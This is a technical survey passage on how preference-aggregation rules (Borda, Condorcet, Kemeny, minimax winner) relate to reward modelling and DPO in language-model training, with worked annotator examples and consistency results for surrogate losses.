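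In simulations with 1,000 preference pairs and ten possible responses per prompt, all the methods performed well when the true link was logistic. As the link moved towards the flat curve above, DPO's average reward fell, while OSPO did best throughout. RSPO also did worse, because its practical version uses a logistic loss. Kallus then trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on simulated preferences for 5,000 prompts. DPO again did worse under the wrong link, and RSPO was the steadiest of the new methods. Kallus advises reading this result qualitatively because there were only four runs. Both experiments generated every preference from a single reward function, so neither could contain a preference cycle, and the method's guarantees do not cover cycles.

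### Estimating the scores efficiently

Shah and Wainwright show that simply counting wins is close to the best way to find the responses with the highest Borda scores. They call the method "Copeland counting", but it counts every comparison won and not majorities won, so in the terms used here it is Borda's rule. With n responses, let m be the expected number of comparisons that involve each one. Counting wins finds the top k responses with probability at least 1 − 1/n¹⁴ if the Borda gap between the kth and the next is at least

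8 √(log n / m).

This guarantee assumes nothing about the preference probabilities. If the gap may be as small as one seventh of √(log n / m), every method has some table of preferences on which it fails at least one time in seven, even if the data are known to come from a Bradley–Terry model. The number of comparisons per response therefore has to grow like log n divided by the squared gap, and a better method could improve only the constant. The gap required by the guarantee is 56 times this lower threshold, so there may be a good deal of room for improvement in practice.

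In their simulations, Shah and Wainwright tried to identify the 125 items with the highest Borda scores out of 500. One test added an item that always beat a quarter of the others and always lost to the rest. Counting wins still found the right set every time, while Spectral MLE, a method designed for Bradley–Terry data, did not. The result shows that cycles do not make Borda scores hard to estimate, but it does not show whether those scores are the right target.

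Their experiments with paid online workers are more informative on that point, because the questions had known answers. Workers judged distances between cities, the pitch of piano keys and the number of spelling mistakes in a text, and got between 17% and 40% of their comparisons wrong. Counting wins recovered the top quarter of the items more accurately than Spectral MLE in all three tasks, although the largest task had only 16 items.

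Borda's rule has a similar advantage when a learner can choose which pair to compare next, a problem known as dueling bandits. Chen, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Combinatorial Pure Exploration for Dueling Bandits*, reduce the search for a Borda winner to the ordinary bandit problem, in which each option gives a random reward and the learner looks for the option with the highest average. A response's reward is 1 if it beats a randomly drawn opponent and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is its Borda score. To find a Condorcet winner, Chen and colleagues have to assume that one exists.

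Learning while serving users is harder. Borda regret is the total amount by which the responses the learner uses fall short of the best Borda score. Aadirupa Saha, Tomer Koren and Yishay Mansour proved in 2021 that, with K responses and T rounds, a learner can keep this regret to about K^(1/3) T^(2/3), even if preferences change arbitrarily from round to round. The target stays well defined because some response always has the best average score. They also proved that no learner can do substantially better, whereas ordinary bandit regret grows only with the square root of T. To measure a response's Borda score, the learner has to compare it with random opponents, many of them poor. This matters much more to a developer who collects comparisons from live users than to one who pays annotators to compare stored responses.

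### How Borda treats majorities and cycles

When preferences form a cycle, these methods have no true order to recover. Anyone defending Borda in the 100-annotator example therefore needs another reason for choosing A, given that 60 annotators prefer C.

One reason to prefer Borda is that it takes the size of majorities into account. In the example, A's 60-point win over B outweighs its 20-point loss to C. Copeland's rule ignores the size of majorities, which *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking* (2025) identifies as a key drawback. The paper's remedy is to count near-even contests as half a point each, which requires a threshold for "near-even" that Borda does not need.

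Borda also never ranks a Condorcet loser first, meaning a response that loses to every other by majority. Such a response has a Borda score below one half. Since P(y ≻ z) + P(z ≻ y) = 1, the average Borda score over the pool is one half, so some other response scores higher.

Minimax can select a response that loses to every other response, which Borda never does. Suppose 300 annotators divide equally among the rankings A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. Within each group, 49% put a fourth response, D, first and 51% put it last. D loses to A, B and C by 2 points each, while each of the others loses once by 33 points, so minimax selects D. Borda ranks D last, with an average win rate of 0.49, and the others tie at about 0.503.

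The mathematician Donald Saari has given a more direct argument about cycles. We can group 60 of the 100 annotators into a block with 20 for each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Every response comes first, second and third equally often in this block, so Saari would treat it as a tie. Of the other 40 annotators, 15 have the ranking A, B, C; 20 have C, A, B; and 5 have A, C, B. They split 20 to 20 between A and C, all prefer A to B, and prefer C to B by 25 to 15. C's whole majority over A came from the block that Saari regards as tied. Removing that block lowers every Borda total by 60 points and leaves the Borda order unchanged.

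A defender of majority rule can reply that 40 of those 60 people prefer C to A. The group's preferences balance out only when ranking all three responses together. If the choice is between producing A and producing C, B's position in their rankings may seem irrelevant, and discarding their votes is hard to justify.

Saari's cancellation fits well with an older result. In 1974 Peyton Young proved that Borda's is the only rule for choosing winners that meets four conditions:

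- It treats all responses alike.
- With a single annotator, it picks that annotator's favourite.
- If annotators split evenly on every pair, all responses tie.
- If two separate groups have winners in common, exactly those responses win when the groups merge.

The last condition, consistency, appeals to developers who combine data from two groups of annotators. If A is the best response in each dataset, it would be odd for another response to win in the combined data. This cannot happen under Borda if both datasets use the same comparison pool, because each response's combined score is a weighted average of its two separate scores.

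But consistency is a demanding condition. Young showed that any consistent rule that treats annotators equally and alternatives equally must be a points system (Maskin, 2024, *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*). No points system always picks the Condorcet winner, so anyone who thinks a rule must do so will reject consistency.

### Irrelevant alternatives and strength of preference

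The best-known objection to Borda is that changing how voters rank a third response can reverse the order of two others. Maskin gives an example in which 45% of voters rank x, z, y and 55% rank y, x, z. The Borda scores are 0.725 for x, 0.55 for y and 0.225 for z. Now suppose the first group ranks x, y, z instead. The score of y rises to 0.775 and y overtakes x, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. This violates Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

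Maskin replies that z's position is evidence of how strongly people prefer x to y. Suppose someone's utilities for the three alternatives are 10, 6 and 0 in some order. The utilities of x and y differ by 10 if z lies between them, by 4 if z comes last, and by 6 if z comes first. An observer who has no prior reason to distinguish the alternatives should therefore expect a larger difference when z lies in between.

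He proposes a weaker condition that permits this inference. The collective order of x and y may depend only on how each person orders them and how many alternatives that person places between them. The condition still rules out plurality voting, in which a third candidate can split another's support and make a rival win whom most voters like less.

The weaker condition implies Borda's rule when everyone holds one of the three rankings in the textbook cycle. Everyone who prefers B to A ranks C between them, and nobody who prefers A to B does. If the rule treats annotators equally, the order of A and B can therefore depend only on the share of people who rank B, C, A. If it also treats responses equally, the order of B and C depends in the same way on the share who rank C, A, B, and the order of C and A on the share who rank A, B, C. When each share is one third, all three pairs must tie, because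 otherwise the collective ranking would be cyclic. Maskin also requires that moving A up relative to B in someone's ranking break a tie in A's favour. So A must rank above B exactly when fewer than a third of people hold B, C, A, which is Borda's rule. Majority rule uses a cutoff of one half instead, and it produces a cycle whenever all three shares are below that.

This argument does not extend to populations with other rankings. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules for three candidates that meet the same conditions for every possible set of rankings but differ greatly from Borda. Maskin's full theorem therefore adds continuity and a much weaker form of Young's consistency. This weaker form requires that if several groups produce the same strict ranking, the top alternative in that ranking stays on top when the groups merge. The theorem assumes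 a continuum of voters, and *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends it to finitely many voters using an axiom that limits the effect of small changes in preferences.

Weakening Arrow's condition does not by itself favour Borda. In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) weaken it differently, add five other axioms and arrive at a rule called Split Cycle, which discards the narrowest majority in each cycle. In the 100-annotator example, Split Cycle discards B's win over C and leaves C undefeated. The choice between the two approaches depends largely on whether z's position is good evidence of how strongly annotators prefer x to y. For language models this is doubtful when z is a close paraphrase of x, because z's place between x and y is then weak evidence of how far apart they are. A developer can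 see this by reading the responses.

### Bland responses and misreporting

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring responses that are broadly acceptable over those with narrower but stronger support. They also report the classic complaint that bland responses can beat distinctive ones. Maskin's first population illustrates both points, because Borda picks x, which nobody ranks last, over y, which 55% rank first and 45% rank last. A developer who has to serve everyone with a single model may be sensible to avoid a response that nearly half of users like least. Doing so is less attractive for a request such as a poem, where an inoffensive response may not please anyone very much.

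The comparisons alone cannot show whether y's supporters care more than its opponents. Also, x wins only because it beats z unanimously, while y beats z by 55 to 45. Without z in the pool, y would win, so the complaint is strongest when the pool contains weak responses that no developer would consider producing.

Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the 100-annotator example, A leads with 120 points to C's 105 and B's 75. Forty annotators rank C first, A second and B last. If 20 of them claim to prefer B to A, the totals become 105 for C, 100 for A and 95 for B, so C, their favourite, wins. If all 40 do so, B, their least favourite, wins with 115.

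Borda shares this problem with other voting rules. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule that picks a single winner from three or more possible winners sometimes rewards misreporting, unless one person always decides the result. In typical preference collection, annotators judge only a few pairs and don't see other people's answers, so it is hard for them to know which lie would help. This offers little protection against an organised group, such as a contractor that supplies a fifth of the comparisons and tells its staff to mark down a particular kind of response.

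## The case for following majorities, and which losses do so

Borda can pass over a response that beats all the others, as it did when six annotators changed their rankings. This is harder to defend than its choice of A in the cycle of 100 annotators, where every response loses to some other and any choice leaves a majority wanting a different one. For a clearer case, suppose that 55 annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another 40 rank them B, C, A, and 5 rank them C, B, A. A then beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 95 to 5. There is no cycle, A is the Condorcet winner, and more than half of the annotators put it first. But Borda chooses B, with a score of 0.70 against 0.55 for A and 0.25 for C. A Bradley–Terry fit to evenly compared pairs also ranks B first and predicts that B beats A 61% of the time.

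Voting theorists call a rule Condorcet consistent if it picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. People who want a training target to be Condorcet consistent usually also think a full ranking should overrule as few majorities as possible. Below, "the acyclic example" means the population just described, and "the cyclic example" means the earlier one, in which A beats B by 80 to 20, B beats C by 55 to 45 and C beats A by 60 to 40.

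### Arguments for majority rule

One argument for following majorities is that the result is stable. If a model produces B in the acyclic example, switching it to A would please 55 people and displease 45. Once it produces A, no further switch has majority support. A competitor could therefore win a head-to-head vote against a model that produces B, but not against one that produces A.

Another argument is that B's lead depends entirely on C. B loses to A directly and overtakes it only by beating C by a larger margin than A does, although C loses to both and nobody proposes to produce it. If the developer drops C from the list, Borda picks A too. A Condorcet winner never depends on weak rivals in this way, because it still beats every remaining response when others are removed.

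A defender of Borda can again prefer B as the broadly acceptable response, since nobody ranks it last and 45 people rank A last. The rankings don't show how strongly either group feels.

Measurement error provides another argument for following majorities. Borda recovers the true order of quality under any common link function. Majority rule does too, because a better response then wins more than half its comparisons with a worse one. The two rules differ only when no common link fits. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes one way this could happen. Annotators have limited attention, and some differences in quality are easier to see than others, so the log-odds of preferring one response to another are the true quality gap multiplied by an attention factor that varies from pair to pair.

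In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators easily see the difference between B and C but find A hard to compare with either, perhaps because it takes a different approach to the question. With suitable attention factors, A beats each of the others about 60% of the time, and B beats C about 88% of the time. Every majority prefers the better answer, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A. If the size of a majority mostly reflects how easy the comparison was, a developer has reason to trust the direction of each majority more than its size.

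This helps majority rule only if majorities prefer the better response. Xing's model also includes defaults, such as a liking for familiar formats, which add to the log-odds regardless of the quality gap. A strong enough default makes the majority prefer the worse response, and following majorities then gives the wrong order too.

### The Kemeny ranking

When majorities form a cycle, a ranking has to contradict at least one of them. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the greatest total agreement with the votes. For each possible ranking, add up the share of annotators who agree with it on each pair, then divide by the number of pairs. The cyclic example has six rankings to check:

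| Ranking | Average pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| C, A, B | 0.617 |
| A, B, C | 0.583 |
| A, C, B | 0.550 |
| B, C, A | 0.450 |
| C, B, A | 0.417 |
| B, A, C | 0.383 |

The Kemeny ranking is C, A, B. It contradicts only the smallest of the three majorities, the 55 annotators who prefer B to C. The Bradley–Terry order is A, C, B, which contradicts that majority and the 60 annotators who prefer C to A. No ranking can reach 0.65, the figure for siding with the majority on every pair.

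If the majorities contain no cycle, the Kemeny ranking follows all of them. In the acyclic example, the Kemeny ranking A, B, C has an average agreement of 0.683, compared with 0.65 for the Borda ranking B, A, C. The Kemeny ranking also puts a Condorcet winner first, even when the responses below it form a cycle. If a ranking placed the Condorcet winner lower, moving it to the top would reverse only its comparisons with the responses it passed, and a majority agrees with each reversal.

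The rule also has a statistical justification. Suppose there is a true ranking and each annotator judges any pair correctly with the same probability q > 1/2, independently of other judgments. A ranking that agrees with k out of n judgments then has likelihood q^k (1 − q)^(n−k), which rises with k. The Kemeny ranking maximizes k, so it is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true ranking. Bradley–Terry instead assumes that mistakes become rarer as the gap in quality grows. Neither assumption fits the acyclic example, because a constant error rate cannot explain majorities of both 55% and 95%, and no Bradley–Terry scores reproduce the table.

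### What it means for a loss to be consistent

Maximising agreement means minimising the zero–one loss, which counts a comparison as 1 if the model predicts the wrong winner and 0 otherwise. Developers cannot easily train a neural network on this loss directly, because small changes in the model usually leave it unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero. They therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, such as the Bradley–Terry loss. A surrogate is consistent for a target if every model that minimises the surrogate with unlimited data also does as well as possible on the target.

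Consistency depends on which models the developer allows. First take a predictor f(y, z) that can give any number for any pair, with a positive number meaning that it expects y to win. If a share p of annotators prefers y, the logistic loss on that pair is smallest at

f(y, z) = log(p / (1 − p)),

which is positive exactly when p is above one half. Minimising the loss therefore predicts the majority's choice on every pair. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, state this standard result for preference learning and add a calibration inequality, which limits the damage when training stops short of the minimum. Let L be the predictor's average logistic loss and L* the lowest possible loss. Let P be the predictor's accuracy, the share of annotator choices it predicts correctly, and let P* be the highest possible accuracy. Then

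P* − P ≤ √(2(L − L*)).

The proof bounds the accuracy lost on each pair, then averages over pairs. If the predicted probability is q, the excess logistic loss on a pair is the KL divergence between p and q, and by Pinsker's inequality |p − q| is at most the square root of half that divergence. A predictor loses accuracy only when p and q fall on opposite sides of one half, and the accuracy lost is then at most 2|p − q|. For DPO, as Wills and colleagues point out, P measures how often training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other's. Both probabilities can fall while that ratio rises, so high accuracy does not guarantee better output.

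The result does not carry over to reward models, because a reward model's predictions have to be differences between scores, f(y, z) = r(y) − r(z). No scores can predict all three majorities in the cyclic example. Any scores that rank A above B and B above C do so in the acyclic example, but the loss is lowest at scores that don't give this order. The average loss is 0.595 at the fitted scores and 0.606 at the best scores that tie A with B. A Bradley–Terry reward model can therefore miss the majority order even when it could represent that order.

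The calibration inequality still applies to score differences, but the bound it gives is loose here. In the cyclic example, the fitted model's excess loss is 0.049 per comparison, which bounds the shortfall in accuracy at 31 percentage points. The actual shortfall is 10 points, from 65% to 55%.

### Conditions for recovering the majority order

Before RLHF, researchers met the same problem when building search engines and recommender systems. *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2010) showed that many common surrogate losses for ranking are inconsistent, even when the data contain little noise. Their slides include a three-item example, which we can illustrate with counts chosen for the purpose. Item 1 wins its only comparison with item 2, item 2 wins all ten comparisons with item 3, and item 1 wins 14 of its 16 comparisons with item 3. Every majority agrees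 with the order 1, 2, 3. Item 1's net lead over item 3 is 12 comparisons, more than the other two leads combined, but Duchi and colleagues show that this condition does not guarantee the right order. With these counts, the logistic fit puts item 2 above item 1 by 0.41. Item 1's two losses to item 3 hold its score down, and its single win over item 2 is too little evidence to make up the difference.

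The paper offers a different loss that is consistent when noise is low. Each comparison adds the loser's score minus the winner's to the loss, and a penalty keeps the scores from growing without limit. Duchi and colleagues show that minimizing this loss ranks the items by total wins minus total losses. This gives the right order in the three-item example, where the totals are 13, 9 and −22. But if every pair appears equally often, this is Borda's rule again, which ranks B first in the acyclic example. Low noise is therefore a substantial assumption, because it has to exclude tables like that one.

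A better convex loss cannot in general avoid this restriction, according to the trio's longer paper, *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2012). The paper's target is to minimize the total weight of the comparisons that a ranking gets wrong, so the best ranking is a Kemeny ranking. Finding one is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A tractable convex loss that was consistent for this target would provide such a method, so no such loss exists unless P = NP. The paper adds that the common surrogates do not aggregate preferences, because they fit each person's judgment separately. It also reports that tractable consistency becomes possible with complete preference data.

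The hardness result applies to the worst case with many responses. A prompt with nine responses has only 362,880 possible rankings, and a computer can check them all. When the majorities form no cycle, sorting the responses by their number of majority wins gives the Kemeny ranking. The difficulty for language models is that one reward function has to generalise to responses nobody has compared.

Ordinary methods can succeed under conditions weaker than the Bradley–Terry assumption. In *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014), Rajkumar and Agarwal proved that Borda counting and Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood both converge to an optimal ranking under a "low-noise" condition they defined. Borda counting converges to such a ranking only if the majority winner of each pair also has the higher Borda score. The acyclic example violates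 this requirement, because A beats B but has a Borda score of 0.55 to B's 0.70. Rajkumar and Agarwal also propose a method based on support vector machines that works under a still weaker condition. A developer can check the Borda requirement when many annotators have judged every pair among a few responses, but most preference datasets lack such data.

### Triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences are from anything that scores could reproduce. Let f*(y, z) be the true log-odds that annotators prefer y to z. For three responses, the curl is

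f*(y₁, y₂) + f*(y₂, y₃) + f*(y₃, y₁).

Score differences always have zero curl. In the cyclic example the curl is about 1.99, the same sum that ruled out an exact Bradley–Terry fit earlier. In the acyclic example it is ln(55/45) + ln(95/5) + ln(45/55), or about 2.94.

The triangle-curl of a whole population, written I, is the average squared curl over three responses drawn independently from the comparison pool. Wills and colleagues prove that it is zero exactly when some Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences. If the reward model can represent any scores, its lowest achievable excess loss is at most I/24. They also prove that this loss is at least δ²I/6 if all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ.

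Three independent draws from a uniform pool of three responses are all different with probability 2/9, and the curl is zero whenever a response repeats. In the cyclic example, I is therefore (2/9) × 1.99², or about 0.88. If comparisons of a response with itself count as ties, the actual excess loss is 0.033, between the lower bound of 0.006 (with δ = 0.2) and the upper bound of 0.037. The upper bound is close because, by Xing's analysis, the excess loss for preferences near 50:50 is approximately one eighth of the squared part of the log-odds that scores cannot represent, which equals I/24 for a pool of this kind.

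A larger network cannot remove this loss. Wills and colleagues split the upper bound for a neural reward model into I/24 and a term for the network's limited ability to represent the best scores. The second term shrinks to zero as the network gets deeper and wider, but I depends only on the annotators' preferences and the pool. To prove a positive lower bound on the loss, they assume that the scores are clipped to a fixed range and that no preference is close to unanimous. The examples do not depend on either assumption, because even the best possible scores leave an excess loss of 0.033 in the cyclic example and 0.047 in the acyclic one. More comparisons of the same kind would not remove the loss either, because they reduce only the sampling error.

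Triangle-curl measures how much predictive accuracy a reward model loses by using scores, not whether the majorities form a cycle or whether the loss picks the wrong winner. The acyclic example has more curl than the cyclic one, and a cycle of three 51:49 majorities has a curl of only 0.12. A large curl also doesn't mean that the fitted order is wrong. If A beats B and B beats C by 55 to 45 each, and A beats C by 95 to 5, the curl is about −2.5, but the Borda order still matches every majority.

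Estimating it would also take unusual data, with many annotators labeling each of the three pairs in a triple, because the log-odds are infinite for a pair with a single label. Wills and colleagues leave the design of an estimator to future work.

### Scoring functions and representations

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that no standard surrogate loss gives a meaningful consistency guarantee for neural networks. Wills and colleagues' consistency result lets each pair be predicted independently, while Mohri and Zhong require a scoring function from the start. They assume there is a true order to learn and ask whether minimising the surrogate finds it. Their target is the lowest zero–one loss that any scoring function in the model class can achieve. If annotators disagree, the best scoring function by this measure gives the Kemeny ranking,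 with each pair weighted by how often it appears.

Mohri and Zhong's negative result concerns pairs of nearly identical responses, not cycles. Every model in the class gives two such responses almost equal scores. If annotators always prefer one of them, a model that scores everything zero has almost the lowest possible surrogate loss, but it gets the pair wrong under the paper's convention for ties. A small surrogate loss therefore does not guarantee a small ranking error in general. Mohri and Zhong prove that requiring a minimum gap between scores restores the guarantee, and they scale the gap to the difference in meaning between the responses. Their version of DPO won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons of generated text. The worst case is fairly mild for a developer, since confusing two near-synonyms seldom matters much. A larger gap would also not make contradictory majorities fit a single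 order.

The reward model's internal representation determines which responses it can tell apart. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this to split the excess loss exactly into two parts:

L − L* = E[KL(p ‖ p_φ)] + E[KL(p_φ ‖ q)].

Here p is the true preference probability, q is the model's prediction, and p_φ is the average of p over all responses that the representation φ cannot distinguish. The first part is the information the representation discards. The second, which Dong and colleagues call the agreement cost, is how far the remaining preferences are from fitting any set of scores.

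The textbook cycle, where each response beats the next in two thirds of comparisons, illustrates the split. A coarse representation that cannot tell the first response from the third averages their results against the second, which gives 50%. This hides the cycle, and all of the excess loss comes from discarded information. With a finer representation that separates all three responses, all of the loss is agreement cost.

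If a finer representation keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one, the lowest achievable loss cannot rise, because every earlier reward function is still available. Dong and colleagues conclude that a richer representation can make a reward model worse, but their example does not show this. The best reward in it is constant under either representation, so the total excess loss is the same. In their experiments, the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size, probably because of limited data or imperfect training, neither of which affects the lowest achievable loss.

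### Overruling a unanimous preference

When each response can be scored independently, the Bradley–Terry loss at least respects unanimity. If everyone prefers y to z, and each person's ranking is consistent, y has the higher Borda score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this guarantee no longer holds when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features. The theorem covers the logistic loss and a wide class of other convex losses.

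Their construction gives each response two features. X has the features (2, 1), Y has (1, 1) and Z has (0, 0). Each also has a near-copy: X′ at (2 − ε, 1), Y′ at (1 − ε, 1) and Z′ at (−ε, ε/2), where ε is very small and 1/2 is one coefficient that works. 60% of annotators rank them X, X′, Y, Y′, Z′, Z, and the other 40% rank them Z′, Z, Y′, Y, X′, X, so everyone prefers Z′ to Z. A linear reward can reproduce the majority's whole ranking, for example with a weight of 1 on the first feature and 4 on the second.

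The logistic fit instead spaces the three scores evenly, because the same 60% prefer X to Y and Y to Z. X and Y differ by 1 in the first feature only, while Y and Z differ by 1 in both, so even spacing requires a weight of about zero on the second feature. The fitted weights are roughly 0.27 and 0, and Z′ gets a score of −0.27ε, just below Z. Correcting the order would require a second weight more than twice the first, which would spoil the fit on all the large differences to improve it slightly on one pair.

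Replacing vote shares with majority labels partly solves this problem. Ge and colleagues show that the fit then returns the full majority order whenever a linear reward can produce it. But they also prove that every linear rule based only on majority directions sometimes overrules a unanimous preference. Such a rule treats 100 votes to 0 the same as 51 to 49, so when the features force it to contradict some majority, it may contradict the unanimous one. Even Kemeny's rule, which normally preserves unanimous preferences, can overrule them when restricted to rankings that a linear reward can produce.

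Their remedy builds the ranking from the top, filling each position with the remaining response that has the highest Copeland score, provided that some linear reward can produce the resulting order without contradicting a unanimous preference. This satisfies both requirements and requires solving a manageable number of small optimisation problems, but it only ranks a fixed list of responses and does not provide a loss for training a network. Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found a way to reweight the Bradley–Terry loss that also satisfies both requirements.

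A real reward model learns its features along with its weights, so it is much more flexible than this. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and do not claim to outperform existing methods. The mechanism could still matter when a model represents two responses almost identically but people consistently prefer one, for instance when they differ only by a single wrong digit.

### One annotator per pair

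*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that RLHF works as well as it does, even though the Bradley–Terry loss can overrule majorities, because of how developers collect labels. Annotation is expensive, so each pair of responses usually gets one label. The paper assumes that exactly one annotator judges every pair of responses to a prompt, and that the reward model can score each response freely. The observed share of annotators who prefer a given response in a pair is then always 0 or 1, so the fit follows the Copeland scores in the dataset, as it does with majority labels. The paper proves that the reward model ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and recovers the full majority order if there is one.

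In this theorem, though, the "majority" on each pair is a single person. In the acyclic example, suppose that a different randomly chosen annotator labels each of the three pairs. The possible datasets are:

| Labels collected | Probability |
|---|---|
| B wins both its comparisons | 43% |
| A wins both its comparisons | 30% |
| C wins both its comparisons | 2% |
| The three labels form a cycle | 25% |

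The theorem holds in every row, but B is the Condorcet winner of the labels more often than A, even though A is the Condorcet winner of the population. Fitting many such labels together gives the Borda order again. The result therefore guarantees only that training follows the labels a developer collected, not what most people prefer, which makes it a weak explanation of RLHF's success.

Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a side effect of cost. They advise developers who have several annotators per pair to take a majority vote before fitting rather than rely on single labels. They prove that the vote secures unanimity as well as Condorcet consistency if each pair has enough annotators to identify the population's majority and individual rankings are complete and consistent. With single labels, unanimity can fail. If one annotator's answers form a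 cycle over three responses, all three get the same score even though all the labels on each pair agree.

The main difficulty in following the population's majority is the number of comparisons needed to find it. It takes about 400 comparisons to place a 55:45 split two standard errors from even, and about 10,000 for a 51:49 split. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) gives a method that scores a response by drawing a random opponent and repeating the comparison until the winner is clear. Estimating a Borda score takes only one comparison with each random opponent. Another method in the paper saves comparisons by ignoring close contests that cannot affect the winner, but it must still settle near-even contests between the leading responses.

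### When the majorities form a cycle

Zoghi and colleagues adopt the Copeland winner because one always exists. They also note that voting theorists have proposed many ways to choose a winner when there is no Condorcet winner, but have not agreed on which is best. In the cyclic example, all three responses tie on Copeland score, so the score cannot be used to choose between them.

Kemeny breaks the tie in favour of C, A, B, which overrules the 55 annotators who prefer B to C. If the model produces C, those annotators can raise the same objection that supporters of majority rule raise against Borda in the acyclic example, that 55 of 100 annotators would rather have another response and the developer ignored them because of votes on other pairs. In the textbook cycle, three rankings tie for the highest agreement, at 0.556, and each overrules a two-thirds majority.

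Kemeny's rule uses the sizes of the majorities to determine which one to give up. This weakens the argument from limited attention, which relies on the possibility that a majority's size reflects how easy the comparison was. If B's advantage over C is real but hard to see, the 55:45 result understates it, and Kemeny's rule discards the wrong majority. A majoritarian who distrusts sizes altogether is left with Copeland's tie. If the target is a single response from a top cycle and not a randomised mixture, some majority will always prefer another response.

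## The case for the minimax winner

For any single response in a top cycle, a majority prefers another response. The minimax winner avoids this by letting the model mix its responses, so that no alternative is preferred to the mix more than half the time.

### The game and its solution

In the game behind the minimax winner, two players each pick a response in secret. A player who picks y against z receives the majority margin m(y, z), and the other player loses the same amount. Players may randomise. If one draws from a distribution p and the other from q, the first player's expected payoff is

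m(p, q) = Σ p(y) q(z) m(y, z), summed over all pairs.

A minimax winner is a distribution p with m(p, z) ≥ 0 for every response z.

A minimax winner always exists. Let v be the highest expected payoff that the first player can guarantee. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the second player can keep the first player's expected payoff to at most v, so the highest expected payoff the second player can guarantee is −v. Both players choose from the same list under the same rules, so they can guarantee the same payoff. Therefore v = −v, which means v = 0, and a distribution that guarantees this payoff is a minimax winner. The proof uses only m(y, z) = −m(z, y), so existence doesn't depend on a link function or on whether individuals are consistent.

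In the cyclic example, A beats B by 60 points, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 20. An opponent who always picks A gains 60 against B and loses 20 against C, so to avoid losing on average, the mixture must contain at least three times as much C as B. An opponent who always picks C gains 20 against A and loses 10 against B, so the mixture must contain at least twice as much B as A, and therefore at least six times as much C as A. An opponent who always picks B gains 10 against C and loses 60 against A, so the mixture can contain at most six times as much C as A. Only a mixture of A, B and C in the ratio 1 : 2 : 6 meets all these conditions.

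Every response then ties with the mixture:

- A wins (1/9) × 50% + (2/9) × 80% + (6/9) × 40% = 50%.
- B wins (1/9) × 20% + (2/9) × 50% + (6/9) × 55% = 50%.
- C wins (1/9) × 60% + (2/9) × 45% + (6/9) × 50% = 50%.

In any cycle of three, the same argument makes each response's weight proportional to the margin between the other two, so the weight doesn't measure the response's quality. Here the margins are 0.10 between B and C, 0.20 between A and C, and 0.60 between A and B. C gets a large weight because an opponent could otherwise exploit A's big win over B.

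Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, solve the game for populations that contain only the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If each group is smaller than half the population, the minimax winner produces each response with probability one minus twice the share of people who rank it second. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, it produces A 50% of the time, C 30% and B 20%. Borda would choose B, with a score of 0.55 against 0.525 for A and 0.425 for C, because so many people rank it second. Anyone who values broadly acceptable responses may find it hard to accept that the minimax winner produces B least often.

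If there is a Condorcet winner, always producing it is the only minimax winner, since any mixture that sometimes produces something else loses to it on average. In the acyclic example, the model therefore always produces A. Liu and colleagues prove that if there is no Condorcet winner and no two responses exactly tie, the minimax winner mixes at least three responses. It can't mix only two, because a minimax winner ties with every response it uses, and a mixture of two can do that only if they tie with each other.

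### Kreweras, Fishburn and the axioms

Germain Kreweras published the rule in 1965, using only the direction of each majority. Peter Fishburn arrived at it independently in 1984, but his version also used the size of each majority. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered it in one version or the other.

Dudík and colleagues extended the minimax winner from single actions to policies, which map a context, such as a user's search query, to an action. They treat each policy as an option in the game and average the results over contexts. The solution is a randomised policy that no policy in the class beats more than half the time. This resembles language-model training, where a developer can choose only among the policies that a network can represent. The guarantee applies on average over prompts, so the model may still lose to another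 policy on particular prompts.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, gave the main theoretical argument for the rule. They start from two conditions:

- **Population-consistency:** if two separate groups would choose the same distribution, the merged group may choose it too.
- **Composition-consistency:** if annotators always rank some responses next to each other, as variants of one response, adding variants leaves the probabilities of all other responses unchanged. The variants divide their joint probability as they would if nothing else were available.

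The minimax winner is population-consistent because the margins in a merged group are a weighted average of the margins in its parts, so a distribution that no response beats in either part is also unbeaten in the whole. Brandl and colleagues prove that no non-random rule meets both conditions and that, given some technical requirements such as continuity, the minimax winner is the only randomised rule that does.

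Population-consistency is a slightly weaker form of the condition that H. Peyton Young used to characterise Borda's rule. Young and Arthur Levenglick showed in 1978 that a non-random rule cannot satisfy both population-consistency and Condorcet consistency. The minimax winner satisfies both, and Brandl and colleagues present their theorem as one possible resolution of the dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

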